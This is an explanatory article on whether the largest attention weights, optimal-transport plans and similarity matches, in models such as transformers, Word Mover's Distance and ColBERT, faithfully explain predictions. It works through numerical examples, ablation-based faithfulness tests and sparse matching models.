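# Whether the largest attention or matching weights explain a model's predictions

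## What are these matrices, and what would count as an explanation?

To produce an answer, many machine-learning models compute a table with a number for each pair of input parts. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, these numbers are attention weights. In a model that compares two texts, images or molecules, they may be similarity scores, or amounts of mass moved from the parts of one to the parts of the other. People often look for the largest numbers and treat the corresponding parts of the input as the reason for the model's answer. They usually display the numbers as a heatmap, which shades each word, image patch or atom according to its number.

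*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives an example that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces. A model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to answer "Where is Sandra?" Its largest attention weight falls on the second "garden". Because that word is also the right answer, a reader who sees a heatmap of the weights will probably conclude that the model found Sandra's sentence and took the place from it. Jain and Wallace also show a heatmap in which the word "waste" stands out in a film review that a model rates as negative. They reject the inference that this word is largely responsible for the rating, though they call it tempting. Other researchers have disputed their reasons ever since.

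Whether the inference is any good depends on how the model computes the numbers, and on how much the word "because" has to carry.

### How attention weights arise

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position. Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the vector at each position. To update one position, the model scores every position by taking the dot product of the updated position's query with that position's key, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

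Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this for all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a key. Dot products grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from, so they divided by √d.

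One row is easy to compute by hand. Let d be 4, let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the three keys be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each exponential by their total, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (0.755, 0.335).

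Only the differences between scores matter in this calculation. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 would give the same row of weights as 2, 1 and 0. So a weight of 0.665 means that the first key suits the query better than the other two do, but not necessarily that it suits the query well. The weights always add up to the same total, even if none of the keys suits the query well.

An attention head is a unit with its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. The original transformer has eight heads in every attention layer. Some layers perform self-attention, where queries, keys and values all come from the same text. Others connect two texts. In translation, their queries come from the translation so far and their keys and values from the source sentence, so each matrix of attention weights has a row for each word of the translation and a column for each word of the source. The model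 has six self-attention layers in the half that reads the source and six layers of each kind in the half that writes the translation, so one sentence pair produces 144 matrices of attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues looked at some of them and suggested that self-attention could, as a "side benefit", make models more interpretable, since many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

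The models behind the Sandra and film-review heatmaps are simpler. A recurrent network reads the text word by word and produces a vector for each word. A single query (for Sandra, a vector that represents the question) then yields one row of weights, with one weight per word, so there is no need to choose among heads.

### How a transport plan arises

The other main source of matching matrices is optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that Gaspard Monge began in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich put into its present form in 1942. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes it as comparing distributions "by asking how mass should move".

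*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard textbook, explains the problem with warehouses and factories. Warehouse i holds an amount aᵢ of some raw material, factory j needs an amount bⱼ, and moving one unit from i to j costs Cᵢⱼ. The table of all these prices is the cost matrix. A transport plan, or coupling, is a matrix P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j. Its rows must sum to the stocks aᵢ and its columns to the needs bⱼ, and no entry may be negative. Among all plans that meet these conditions, the optimal one minimises the total bill:

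Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

*Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) compares two texts by treating the words or sentences of one as the warehouses and those of the other as the factories. A neural network turns each piece of text into a vector, and the cost of a pair is the distance between its two vectors. Pᵢⱼ then measures how strongly the model aligns piece i with piece j.

Two warehouses and two factories are enough to show how a plan differs from attention. Each warehouse holds half a unit and each factory needs half a unit. In the attention column, the warehouses serve as queries, the factories serve as keys, and the score is minus the cost.

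| Route | Cost per unit | Optimal transport plan | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| A to 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| B to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| B to 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |

The lowest-cost route in the table, A to 1, carries nothing. Using it would force B to supply factory 2 at a cost of 6, raising the total cost from 2.5 to 3.5. Each entry in a transport plan depends on the whole cost matrix, so even the best available match can get zero. Attention doesn't constrain the column totals. Each row of weights sums to 1 independently of the others, and because both rows favour factory 1, its column sums to 1.86 while factory 2's sums to 0.14.

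The two calculations are still closely related. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves that a row of softmax attention is the exact solution to a transport problem. In this problem, one query distributes one unit of mass over the keys, with no constraint on the column totals and with a term (entropy regularisation) that rewards spreading the mass out. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, reach the same relation through Sinkhorn's algorithm, a common way to compute a transport plan. The algorithm exponentiates the scores, then rescales the rows and the columns in turn until both have the right totals. Softmax attention is the result after the rows are rescaled for the first time. Sander and colleagues built transformers that continue until rows and columns both sum to 1, which usually took three to five steps, and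 *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) follows their implementation.

Fixing the column totals changes what a large entry can mean. Sander and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score in a column leaves the result of Sinkhorn's algorithm unchanged, so a key that suits all queries equally well gets no extra weight for it. Under the softmax, the same key would get more weight in every row, and a reader of the heatmap might mistake this for a specific match. But in three ordinary transformers, which classified images, translated German and recognised 3D shapes, Sander and colleagues found that most column totals moved towards 1 during training, although the softmax did not require it.

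Some models use neither procedure and compute a plain similarity matrix. Its entries are raw scores, and its rows and columns do not have to sum to a fixed total, so one entry can be large without making others smaller.

### Reading off the largest entries

The practice at issue is to take the k largest entries of any of these matrices, or every entry above a threshold, and present the corresponding inputs as the reason for the output. When the matrix relates two texts, each selected entry corresponds to a pair of inputs, one from each text. Swanson and colleagues give the example of a support forum that suggests similar posts. The model links pieces of the two posts, and the linked pairs are presented as the justification for calling the posts similar. Chaszczewicz lists several papers from 2015 onwards that highlight the words with the largest attention weights to show a network's "reasoning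 process".

The inputs picked out as most important depend partly on the selection rule. Taking the top three always yields three inputs, even from a row whose weights are nearly equal. A threshold avoids that but depends on the length of the text. A perfectly even row gives each token a weight of 0.1 over 10 tokens and 0.001 over 1,000, so a cut-off that makes sense for a tweet can return nothing for a medical record. In a transformer, someone must also choose a layer and a head, or average over them, before finding the largest entry. All of these choices are legitimate, but two people who make them differently can get different "reasons" for the same prediction.

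### What the word "explanation" can claim

Suppose that someone shows the Sandra heatmap and says it explains the answer. They could mean any of the following.

- **The match claim.** The model computed a large weight on this input, or between these two inputs.
- **The dependence claim.** The output would have been different without this input.
- **The process claim.** This match is part of how the model arrived at the output. In Sandra's case, the model located the sentence about her, carried the place forward and turned it into the answer.

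Inspecting the matrix is enough to confirm the match claim. The dependence claim is about what would happen if the input were different, so testing it requires changing the input and running the model again. The process claim requires evidence about the model's intermediate steps.

One of these claims can hold without the next, although they all seem to hold together in an intuitive example. A weight can be large without affecting the output, because later layers may ignore whatever the head moved. The output can also depend on the weighted word without the model using the supposed process. If the story instead has John go to the kitchen and, in the next sentence, Sandra go to the garden, one model might find Sandra by looking up her sentence, while another might always report the last place in the text. Both would answer "garden", both could put their largest weight on that word, and deleting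 it would disrupt both. Only the first model does what the heatmap suggests. Swapping the two sentences would reveal the difference, because the second model would then answer "kitchen".

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), makes a related distinction between what a model encodes and why it makes a prediction. A translation system may represent a sentence's syntax tree in its vectors, where researchers can detect it, but still rely on other cues to translate. Similarly, a large matching weight is present in the computation, but the prediction may not depend on it.

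### Faithful and plausible

The field mostly uses the terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to illustrate that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no audience would find it plausible. Asking the audience which words they would have relied on, and presenting their answer as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

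The Sandra heatmap is plausible because it highlights the word a person would have highlighted, but this is no evidence that it is faithful. Similarly, looking wrong is no evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful. If a heatmap for a film review highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome", we can't tell from the map alone whether it misrepresents the model or the model really relies on function words because of some quirk in its training data.

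Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should not be tested by human judgement, or by whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation. They also argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, as with attention, that claim needs the same checks as any other.

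"Faithful" is used in more than one sense. Jacovi and Goldberg define it in terms of the reasoning process, so their definition requires the process claim. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, applies the word to the inputs that the model relied on most, which is the dependence claim. Experiments on heatmaps mostly use this narrower sense, for the good reason that it can be measured.

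Even in the narrower sense, a heatmap is a limited format. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating a heatmap as an explanation means assuming that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The phrase "not bad" violates the second assumption, since each word's effect depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a determined critic to find counterexamples to any method, and think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on what kinds of input. This seems right, and it makes measurement more important than it would be if a single counterexample could settle whether a method is faithful.

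### Tests that remove inputs

The basic tests all use ablation: they remove part of the input and record what happens to the output.

In the leave-one-out test, Jain and Wallace delete the word at position t, rerun the model, and measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved, as half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible answers. If deleting "waste" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.70, then "waste" scores 0.29. Repeating this for every word gives a second heatmap to compare with the attention weights. The test can underrate repeated words. In the original Sandra story, "garden" occurs twice, and if either one is deleted, a model might still answer by using the other. Both would then score close to zero, even if the model could not answer with both deleted.

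DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep a whole selection of inputs at once. Here m(x) is the probability the model gives its predicted answer on the full input x, and r denotes the selected inputs.

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. If removing the selected words lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and the prediction depended heavily on those words. If keeping only the selected words gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the selected words alone almost reproduce the prediction. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the selected words raises the probability.

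Both formulas need a definite set of inputs, but attention gives every input some weight, so the top-k rule is again used to choose the set. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of words that human annotators marked as evidence in each dataset. Alternatively, they remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and average the results, which makes the score less sensitive to any one cut-off. In all tests of this kind, some of the change in output may come from the damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words, because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data.

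For this reason the scores mean little without a comparison. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weight, by LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the input) and at random. Averaged over the five cut-offs, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for the random ranking. The words that attention ranked highest therefore affected the predictions more than random words did, but less than the words LIME ranked highest. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, comprehensiveness for attention was barely higher than for the random ranking, at 0.036 against 0.029, while LIME scored 0.213.

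## When a score is a sum over matched pairs, is the heaviest pair the most important one?

Even when a model's output is a plain sum over matched pairs, the largest entry of a transport plan may not be the most important one, because the plan contains only one of the two numbers that determine a pair's share of the output. Picking out the largest entries should still work best for this kind of model, since no later layer can discard or change a match and each pair contributes an exact share.

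### Mass times cost

The total that optimal transport minimises is Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ, so a pair contributes its mass multiplied by its cost. Suppose that a plan has three non-zero entries, and that the costs are distances:

| Pair | Mass | Distance | Contribution to the distance | Contribution to nearness (reference 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
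| Third | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The third pair has a tenth of the mass but contributes 0.50 of the total distance of 0.62, or about 81 per cent. The heaviest pair, which someone might pick to explain the distance, contributes less than 10 per cent of it.

People often want to know why two objects are near, which requires a reference distance for comparison. Suppose the reference is 1, perhaps because the model classifies two objects as similar whenever their distance is below 1. The margin is then 1 minus the distance, or 0.38. Because the masses sum to 1, this margin is also a sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes its mass times (1 minus its distance). This reverses the ranking, so the heaviest pair contributes most, while the third pair, whose distance is above 1, counts against classifying the objects as similar.

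Both rankings are correct. As the reference distance grows, the contributions get closer to the proportions of the masses, and with a reference of 100 they are 60.3, 30.1 and 9.6 per cent of the margin. Ranking pairs by mass alone therefore explains why the distance isn't enormous, which is probably not what most readers of a heatmap want to know.

### Word Mover's Distance

Word Mover's Distance, from *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015), is a well-known measure of this form. It drops very common words, gives each remaining word a mass equal to its share of the text, and moves the words of one text to those of the other. Each unit of mass moved between two words adds the distance between their vectors to the total. The vectors come from word2vec, a model that learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it. Kusner and colleagues call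 the measure "highly interpretable" because it breaks down into distances between a few words.

Kusner and colleagues compare "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago". Each sentence keeps four words, so each word has a mass of 0.25, and the plan moves each word to one with a similar meaning. The four matched pairs tie for the largest mass because the masses reflect only the number of words. Their contributions to the distance are 0.45, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18, which add up to 1.07. Kusner and colleagues label the arrows in their diagram with these contributions instead of the masses, which is the right choice if the aim is to explain the distance.

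The heaviest pair can still mislead someone who wants to know why two texts are near. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2021) compares "Obama greets" with "band greets" and with "President speaks". The distance to "band greets" is 0.67, all of it from moving "Obama" to "band", and the distance to "President speaks" is 1.08. "Band greets" is nearer because it shares the word "greets", which contributes zero to the distance. A display of the largest contributions would highlight "Obama" and "band" and leave "greets" blank.

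Sato and colleagues found much the same pattern in real documents. They plotted the distances between matched words in pairs of neighbouring documents. Many were exactly 0, because the two words were identical, and most of the others were close to 1. "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and only slightly farther, 1.342, from "band". If every distance were exactly 0 or 1, the measure would reduce to a comparison of word counts.

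Sato and colleagues' classification results support the same conclusion. Kusner and colleagues had reported about 60 per cent fewer errors than a method based on word counts, but they had not adjusted the counts for text length. When Sato and colleagues did so, the advantage shrank to about 8 per cent, or 5 per cent after they removed duplicate documents. They regard the remaining gain as genuine. But these vectors barely separate "President" from "band", so an arrow from "Obama" to "President" does not show that the measure treats the two as nearly the same thing. The result also held for a second set of word vectors, GloVe, although Sato and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might weaken it.

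### What else sets the size of an entry

The required totals can force a match. When Kusner and colleagues shorten the first sentence to "Obama speaks in Illinois", it has three words with a mass of a third each, while the four words in the sentence about the President still have a quarter each. "Press" must receive its 0.25 from those three words, although the shorter sentence no longer mentions the media. The distance rises from 1.07 to 1.30. Kusner and colleagues think that such short texts may exaggerate the effect, since a longer one would probably contain several similar words. In either case, the column for "press" has the same total as the column for "President", so the total is not evidence of a good match.

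Several plans can also give the same minimum distance. Suppose points at 0 and 1 on a line each hold half a unit, and half a unit must move to each of the points at 2 and 3. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives a total distance of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Any mixture of the two plans gives the same total, so the entry for 0 and 2 can be anything from 0 to 0.5 without affecting the distance. In such cases, the pairs a heatmap highlights depend on the software that solved the problem.

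Duplicated data can produce exact ties between matching plans. In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) created duplicates by resampling their data, then added tiny random noise to break the ties. This gives a single plan, but which of the tied plans it is depends on the noise. Near-ties may well be a bigger problem in practice. If most non-identical words are about equally far apart, as Sato and colleagues found, a slight change in the vectors could rearrange the matches while barely changing the total.

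The third influence is entropy regularisation, which many programs use because it makes the plan faster to compute. They minimise

Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

where the strength ε sets how much the second term, which rewards an even spread, counts. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the solution, Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ, where uᵢ and vⱼ are the factors by which it rescales the rows and columns.

Take two points on each side, each with half a unit, and let the cost be 0 between partners and 1 otherwise. Without regularisation, each diagonal entry is 0.5 and the other two entries are 0. With regularisation, the symmetry of the problem makes a diagonal entry exp(1/ε) times as large as an off-diagonal one, and each row must still sum to 0.5. A diagonal entry is therefore

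0.5 / (1 + exp(−1/ε))

This comes to 0.366 at a strength of 1 and almost 0.5 at a strength of 0.1. As the strength grows without limit, all four entries approach 0.25. With the same points and costs, someone who reports every entry above 0.4 would report two matches at a strength of 0.1 and none at a strength of 1.

Regularisation settles ties by splitting them. In the example on the line, all four entries become 0.25 whatever the regularisation strength ε. An even row may therefore mean that the alternatives are equally good, or only that ε is high.

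### Sharing out a Wasserstein distance

Naumann and colleagues start from the distance itself and ask how much of it each pair supplies. They work with Wasserstein distances, a family that includes the total cost used so far:

W = (Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the score is the sum of mass times distance over the matched pairs. Larger values of p make long distances count for more. The WaX method solves the transport problem, then holds the optimal plan fixed. It then works backwards through the short calculation that remains, in two steps.

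The first step divides the distance among the pairs. In the version they recommend, a pair receives

Rᵢⱼ = W × Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼᵖ / Σₖₗ Pₖₗ Cₖₗᵖ

The second step divides each pair's share among the input features, the measurements that describe each point. For straight-line distance, each feature receives a part proportional to the squared difference between the two points on that feature. In the three-pair example with p = 1, the third pair's share is 0.50. If its two points differ by 3 on one feature and by 4 on another, their distance is 5, and the features receive 9/25 and 16/25 of the share, or 0.18 and 0.32.

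The shares of all pairs add up to W, and so do the shares of all features. Naumann and colleagues call this property conservation. It ensures that no part of W is left out or counted twice, but it doesn't show that the division is right, since a rule that assigned all of W to one arbitrary pair would also conserve the total.

The choice of p can change each pair's share of the distance even if the plan stays the same. With p = 2 and the same three masses, W is 1.59 and the third pair's share rises from 81 to 99.3 per cent. Naumann and colleagues show the effect with a simulated fluid that flows through a bottleneck. The plan is roughly the same for different values of p, but the bottleneck accounts for more of the distance as p grows, which nobody could tell from the plan alone.

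To test the feature scores, they rank the features by score, compute W on the top-ranked ones alone, and subtract the W that remains when those features are missing. They average this difference over every possible number of top features, and a higher average means a better ranking. They used six data sets and five versions of the distance, and compared WaX with three simpler methods. One looks only at the difference between the two groups' means. Another removes one feature at a time and recomputes the distance. The "coupling" method averages the distances between matched points, feature by feature, and ignores p. These are the results for two of the data sets:

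| Data set and p | Difference of means | Removing one feature | Coupling | WaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, p = 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Robot, p = 1 | 0.06 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Crime, p = 10 | 1.56 | 3.57 | 0.91 | 3.57 |
| Robot, p = 10 | 4.81 | 8.29 | −0.68 | 8.33 |

WaX had the highest score, or came within 0.01 of it, in all 30 combinations. It ties with the coupling method at p = 1 by construction, because the two then differ only in scale. The gap at p = 10 is real even though the Robot data are small (118 points on one side and 65 on the other), since the 95 per cent intervals from resampling do not overlap (−4.26 to 3.51 for coupling, 5.25 to 11.06 for WaX). The coupling method already multiplies mass by distance. Mass alone would not rank the features, because an entry of the plan contains no information about individual features.

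Removing one feature at a time did nearly as well as WaX in most cases, but it took 10 to 94 times as long, depending on the data set, because it requires solving a new transport problem for every feature.

### What a fixed plan leaves out

The warehouse example from the previous section shows the error WaX can introduce by keeping the plan fixed instead of solving the problem again. The optimal plan there sends half a unit from A to 2 (cost 3) and half a unit from B to 1 (cost 2), for a total of 2.5. If the cost from A to 2 rises, the fixed plan's total and the lowest possible total both rise by 0.5 per unit of cost until that cost reaches 5. Above 5, the other plan is cheaper, so the lowest possible total stays at 3.5, while the fixed plan's total keeps rising and reaches 6 at a cost of 10.

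The mass on a pair is the rate at which the total changes when that pair's cost changes slightly. If several plans are tied, this rate can depend on whether the cost rises or falls. The rate is different from the pair's share of the total, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone removed the pair.

WaX also leaves out pairs that carry no mass. The route from B to 2 has a cost of 6 and carries nothing, so WaX gives it a share of zero. If its cost were 2, the best plan would use it and the total would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. The total is therefore as high as it is partly because B and 2 are so far apart, but an explanation that holds the plan fixed doesn't capture this.

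The feature-ranking test helps show how much this matters in practice, because it solves the transport problem again after each removal. WaX's high scores suggest that the fixed plan was good enough for ranking features on these data sets. The test does not check the shares of individual pairs, which a heatmap of matches would display.

Naumann and colleagues also tested whether WaX recovers real changes. They took measurements at one hour of the day and a few hours later, drew the two groups from different days so that the true matches were hidden, and compared the feature scores with the true changes on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For household electricity use six hours apart, WaX with the optimal plan scored 0.88. Giving every feature the same score did better, at 0.94, and so did WaX with a completely even plan, at 0.98. On tissue images, where the same samples had been stained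 in two ways, WaX with the optimal plan scored 0.99 or 1.00. Naumann and colleagues say that the method interprets the distance and does not directly describe the real process. Optimal transport assumes that things move as little as possible overall, which is apparently not true of electricity use.

### Best matches in ColBERT

Search engines offer an even simpler sum over pairs. Khattab and Zaharia introduced the search model ColBERT in *ColBERT* (2020). It uses BERT, a transformer that reads text, to compute a vector for each token of the query and, separately, for each token of a document. For every query token, ColBERT finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these best similarities:

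score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that if the similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, the score would count the query tokens that occur in the document. The rule also resembles a shortcut that Kusner and colleagues use to speed up Word Mover's Distance, in which they drop the requirement on the column totals so that each word sends all its mass to its nearest counterpart. ColBERT doesn't constrain column totals either, so several query tokens can match the same document token, though every query token must match one.

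Each best match counts once in ColBERT's score, so it contributes exactly its similarity. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) lists ColBERT among the methods whose individual token pairs can be highlighted with their contributions.

But search engine users see a ranking, which depends on differences between documents' scores. Suppose the two tokens of a query score 0.95 and 0.60 in one document, and 0.94 and 0.30 in another. The first token contributes the most to both scores, but the second token accounts for 0.30 of the first document's 0.31 lead. The competing document plays the same role here as the reference distance did earlier.

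Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, measured importance in this comparative sense. They used 400 queries, each with up to 1,000 passages that a keyword search had selected. They dropped one query word's terms from the sum, ranked the passages again, and computed the correlation between the new and old rankings. A correlation near 1 means the word hardly affected the ranking. For the query "the symptoms of shingles", the correlations were 0.94 for "the", 0.87 for "symptoms", 0.93 for "of" and 0.88 for "shingles".

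Oddly, dropping "shingles" changes the ranking only slightly more than dropping "of". Formal and colleagues suggest that a word may have little effect because most of the preselected passages contain it, or because another query token can substitute for it. In this query, "of" mostly matches "shingles" in the passages. The entry between "of" and "shingles" is an exact part of the score, but a user would have trouble interpreting it in a heatmap.

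They found that ColBERT tends to match rare words exactly, while the vectors of frequent words change a lot with their context. In "when did family feud come out ?", the token "come" matches words outside the query 97 per cent of the time, including "july", "released" and "rodgers". It is hard to tell what a vector at a given position refers to in any transformer, a problem discussed in a later section. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) likewise found that ColBERT's score comes more from important words and exact matches than from common function words, much as in conventional keyword search.

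Some rows of the matrix don't correspond to any word in the query. Khattab and Zaharia pad short queries with placeholder tokens, whose vectors also enter the sum, and describe this step as essential to ColBERT's effectiveness. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) objects that it is hard to explain to users what each placeholder stands for. When Formal and colleagues left out the placeholders and two other special tokens, their measure of search quality fell only from 0.349 to 0.343. A designer may therefore be able to make the matrix readable without losing much search quality.

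Two recent papers give further reasons to interpret a high entry with caution. The standard sum counts every query token equally, but *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) trains a 129-parameter component that gives each token its own weight. A pair then contributes its similarity times its token's weight, so a heatmap of similarities alone would again omit a factor. *ColMate* (2025) searches images of documents, where a matched patch may cover several words or only part of one. It averages over several of the best patches during training to reduce noise, but uses only the single best patch for search because that works better.

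Document length also affects the best match. In a causal encoder, a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so adding text at the end leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, and each query token's best similarity can only rise or stay the same. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, confirmed this length bias on a collection of 56,718 passages. With a causal model, the longer the passages added to the collection, the more they harmed the search results, almost without exception. Two models that read in both directions showed the bias only for unusually short or long passages. So a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a specific match in a passage of 2,000 tokens than in one of 50.

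Edy and colleagues also asked whether the similarities below the best one contain useful information that the sum discards. On 201 queries where the search had failed, they found no consistent pattern that would have helped. Keeping only the best match therefore seems to lose little when ranking documents, but the second-best match matters more when explaining a score. Suppose that a query token's best match scores 0.90 and its second-best 0.88. The best match contributes exactly 0.90, but deleting it would lower the score by only 0.02 if the other vectors stayed the same, because the second-best match would replace it. The contribution therefore overstates how much the score depends on that document token.

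None of this explains why two vectors are similar. If "come" and "released" have a similarity of 0.9, we can't tell from the matrix whether this is because of their meanings, the words around them or something else. The dot product is a sum over the 128 coordinates of ColBERT's vectors, so one could divide it further, as WaX divides a distance among features. But a single coordinate of a learned vector usually has no recognisable meaning.

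Naumann and colleagues tested a partial remedy on two collections of face photographs. They represented the photographs with CLIP, a model that places pictures and words in the same vector space, and searched for the directions along which matched photographs differed most. A hundred directions accounted for 84 per cent of the distance. The words closest to one direction concerned eyewear, and in the photographs it affected most, faces without glasses were matched with faces with glasses. "Eyewear" is a much better answer than "coordinate 59", but people chose that label by looking at words and pictures. A direct test of that label would be to edit the glasses out of the photographs and compute the distance again.

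## Can a model be built so that a few matched pairs carry its whole prediction?

A few matched pairs can carry the whole prediction in a model that ranks documents. Swanson and colleagues built a model that compares two news articles through six pairs of sentences and ranks articles almost as well as models that use hundreds of pairs. The claim is weaker for classification, where another network processes the selected text before the model makes its prediction. In both cases, the pairs can be enough to reproduce the output without showing why the model selected them.

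### Three requirements

Swanson and colleagues want a matching to be explicit, sparse and faithful. It is explicit if the matching matrix is a visible part of the model's computation, and sparse if the matrix has so few non-zero entries that a person can check them all. They call it faithful if the model can predict accurately from the selected text alone and its output is easy to trace to the choice of pairs. They therefore compute the output either as a linear function of the transport plan or with a shallow neural network on top of it.

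The strategy comes from selective rationalisation, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed for text classifiers in 2016. A selector network picks some of the words, and a predictor network receives only those. The predictor can't rely on a word it never receives, so the selection looks like a faithful explanation by construction.

Other researchers have tried to make matchings between sentences sparse. *SparseMAP* (2018) looks for the best matching between the words of two sentences and returns a weighted average of a few candidates. *SPECTRA* (2021) selects a sparse matching but combines the selected text with the original encoded sentences before making a prediction. Words outside the matching can therefore still affect the prediction, which Swanson and colleagues' design is meant to prevent.

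### From n + m − 1 pairs to exactly k

Ordinary optimal transport already gives a fairly sparse plan. If one text has n parts and the other has m, there are nm possible pairs, but some optimal plan uses at most n + m − 1 of them. A plan can be drawn with a dot for each part and a line for each pair that carries mass. If there are n + m or more lines, the drawing contains a loop. Alternately raising and lowering the mass of the pairs around the loop by the same amount keeps each part's total unchanged. It also keeps the total cost unchanged, because otherwise a shift in one of the two directions would lower the cost, and the plan would not be optimal. The shift can therefore continue until some pair's mass reaches zero, which breaks the loop.

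The articles in MultiNews, one of the data sets in the experiments, have 31 sentences on average. Two articles of that length have 961 possible sentence pairs. The bound allows up to 61 of them, which is still too many for a person to check.

Swanson and colleagues reduce the number by adding artificial points before they solve the transport problem. A replica is an exact copy of a part, which lets that part match more than once. A dummy is a point that costs nothing to match, so it absorbs parts that would otherwise have to match something real. They add enough points to make the two sides equal in number and give every point the same mass. An optimal plan then exists that pairs each point with exactly one other, and the pairs without a dummy are the explanation. The three variants differ in which points they add, where n is the size of the shorter text:

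| Variant | Added to the shorter text | Added to the longer text | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-k | k − 1 extra copies of each part; m − kn dummies | Nothing | kn |
| Relaxed one-to-k | k − 1 extra copies of each part; m dummies | kn dummies | At most kn |
| Exact-k | m − k dummies | n − k dummies | k |

Suppose that two forum posts have three sentences each and that k is 2. The exact-k variant adds one dummy to each post. With the following costs, the optimal plan consists of the four entries in bold:

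| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 0 |
| A2 | **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0** |
| Dummy | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

The two real pairs have a total cost of 0.5. The matching leaves out the best single pair, A1 with B1, because the best second pair would then be A3 with B3, for a total of 0.7. Taking the two lowest-cost pairs instead would give A1 with B1 and A2 with B1, which shows sentence B1 twice.

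All selected pairs have the same mass, so their shares of the total depend only on their costs, and readers can't mistake a larger mass for a larger contribution.

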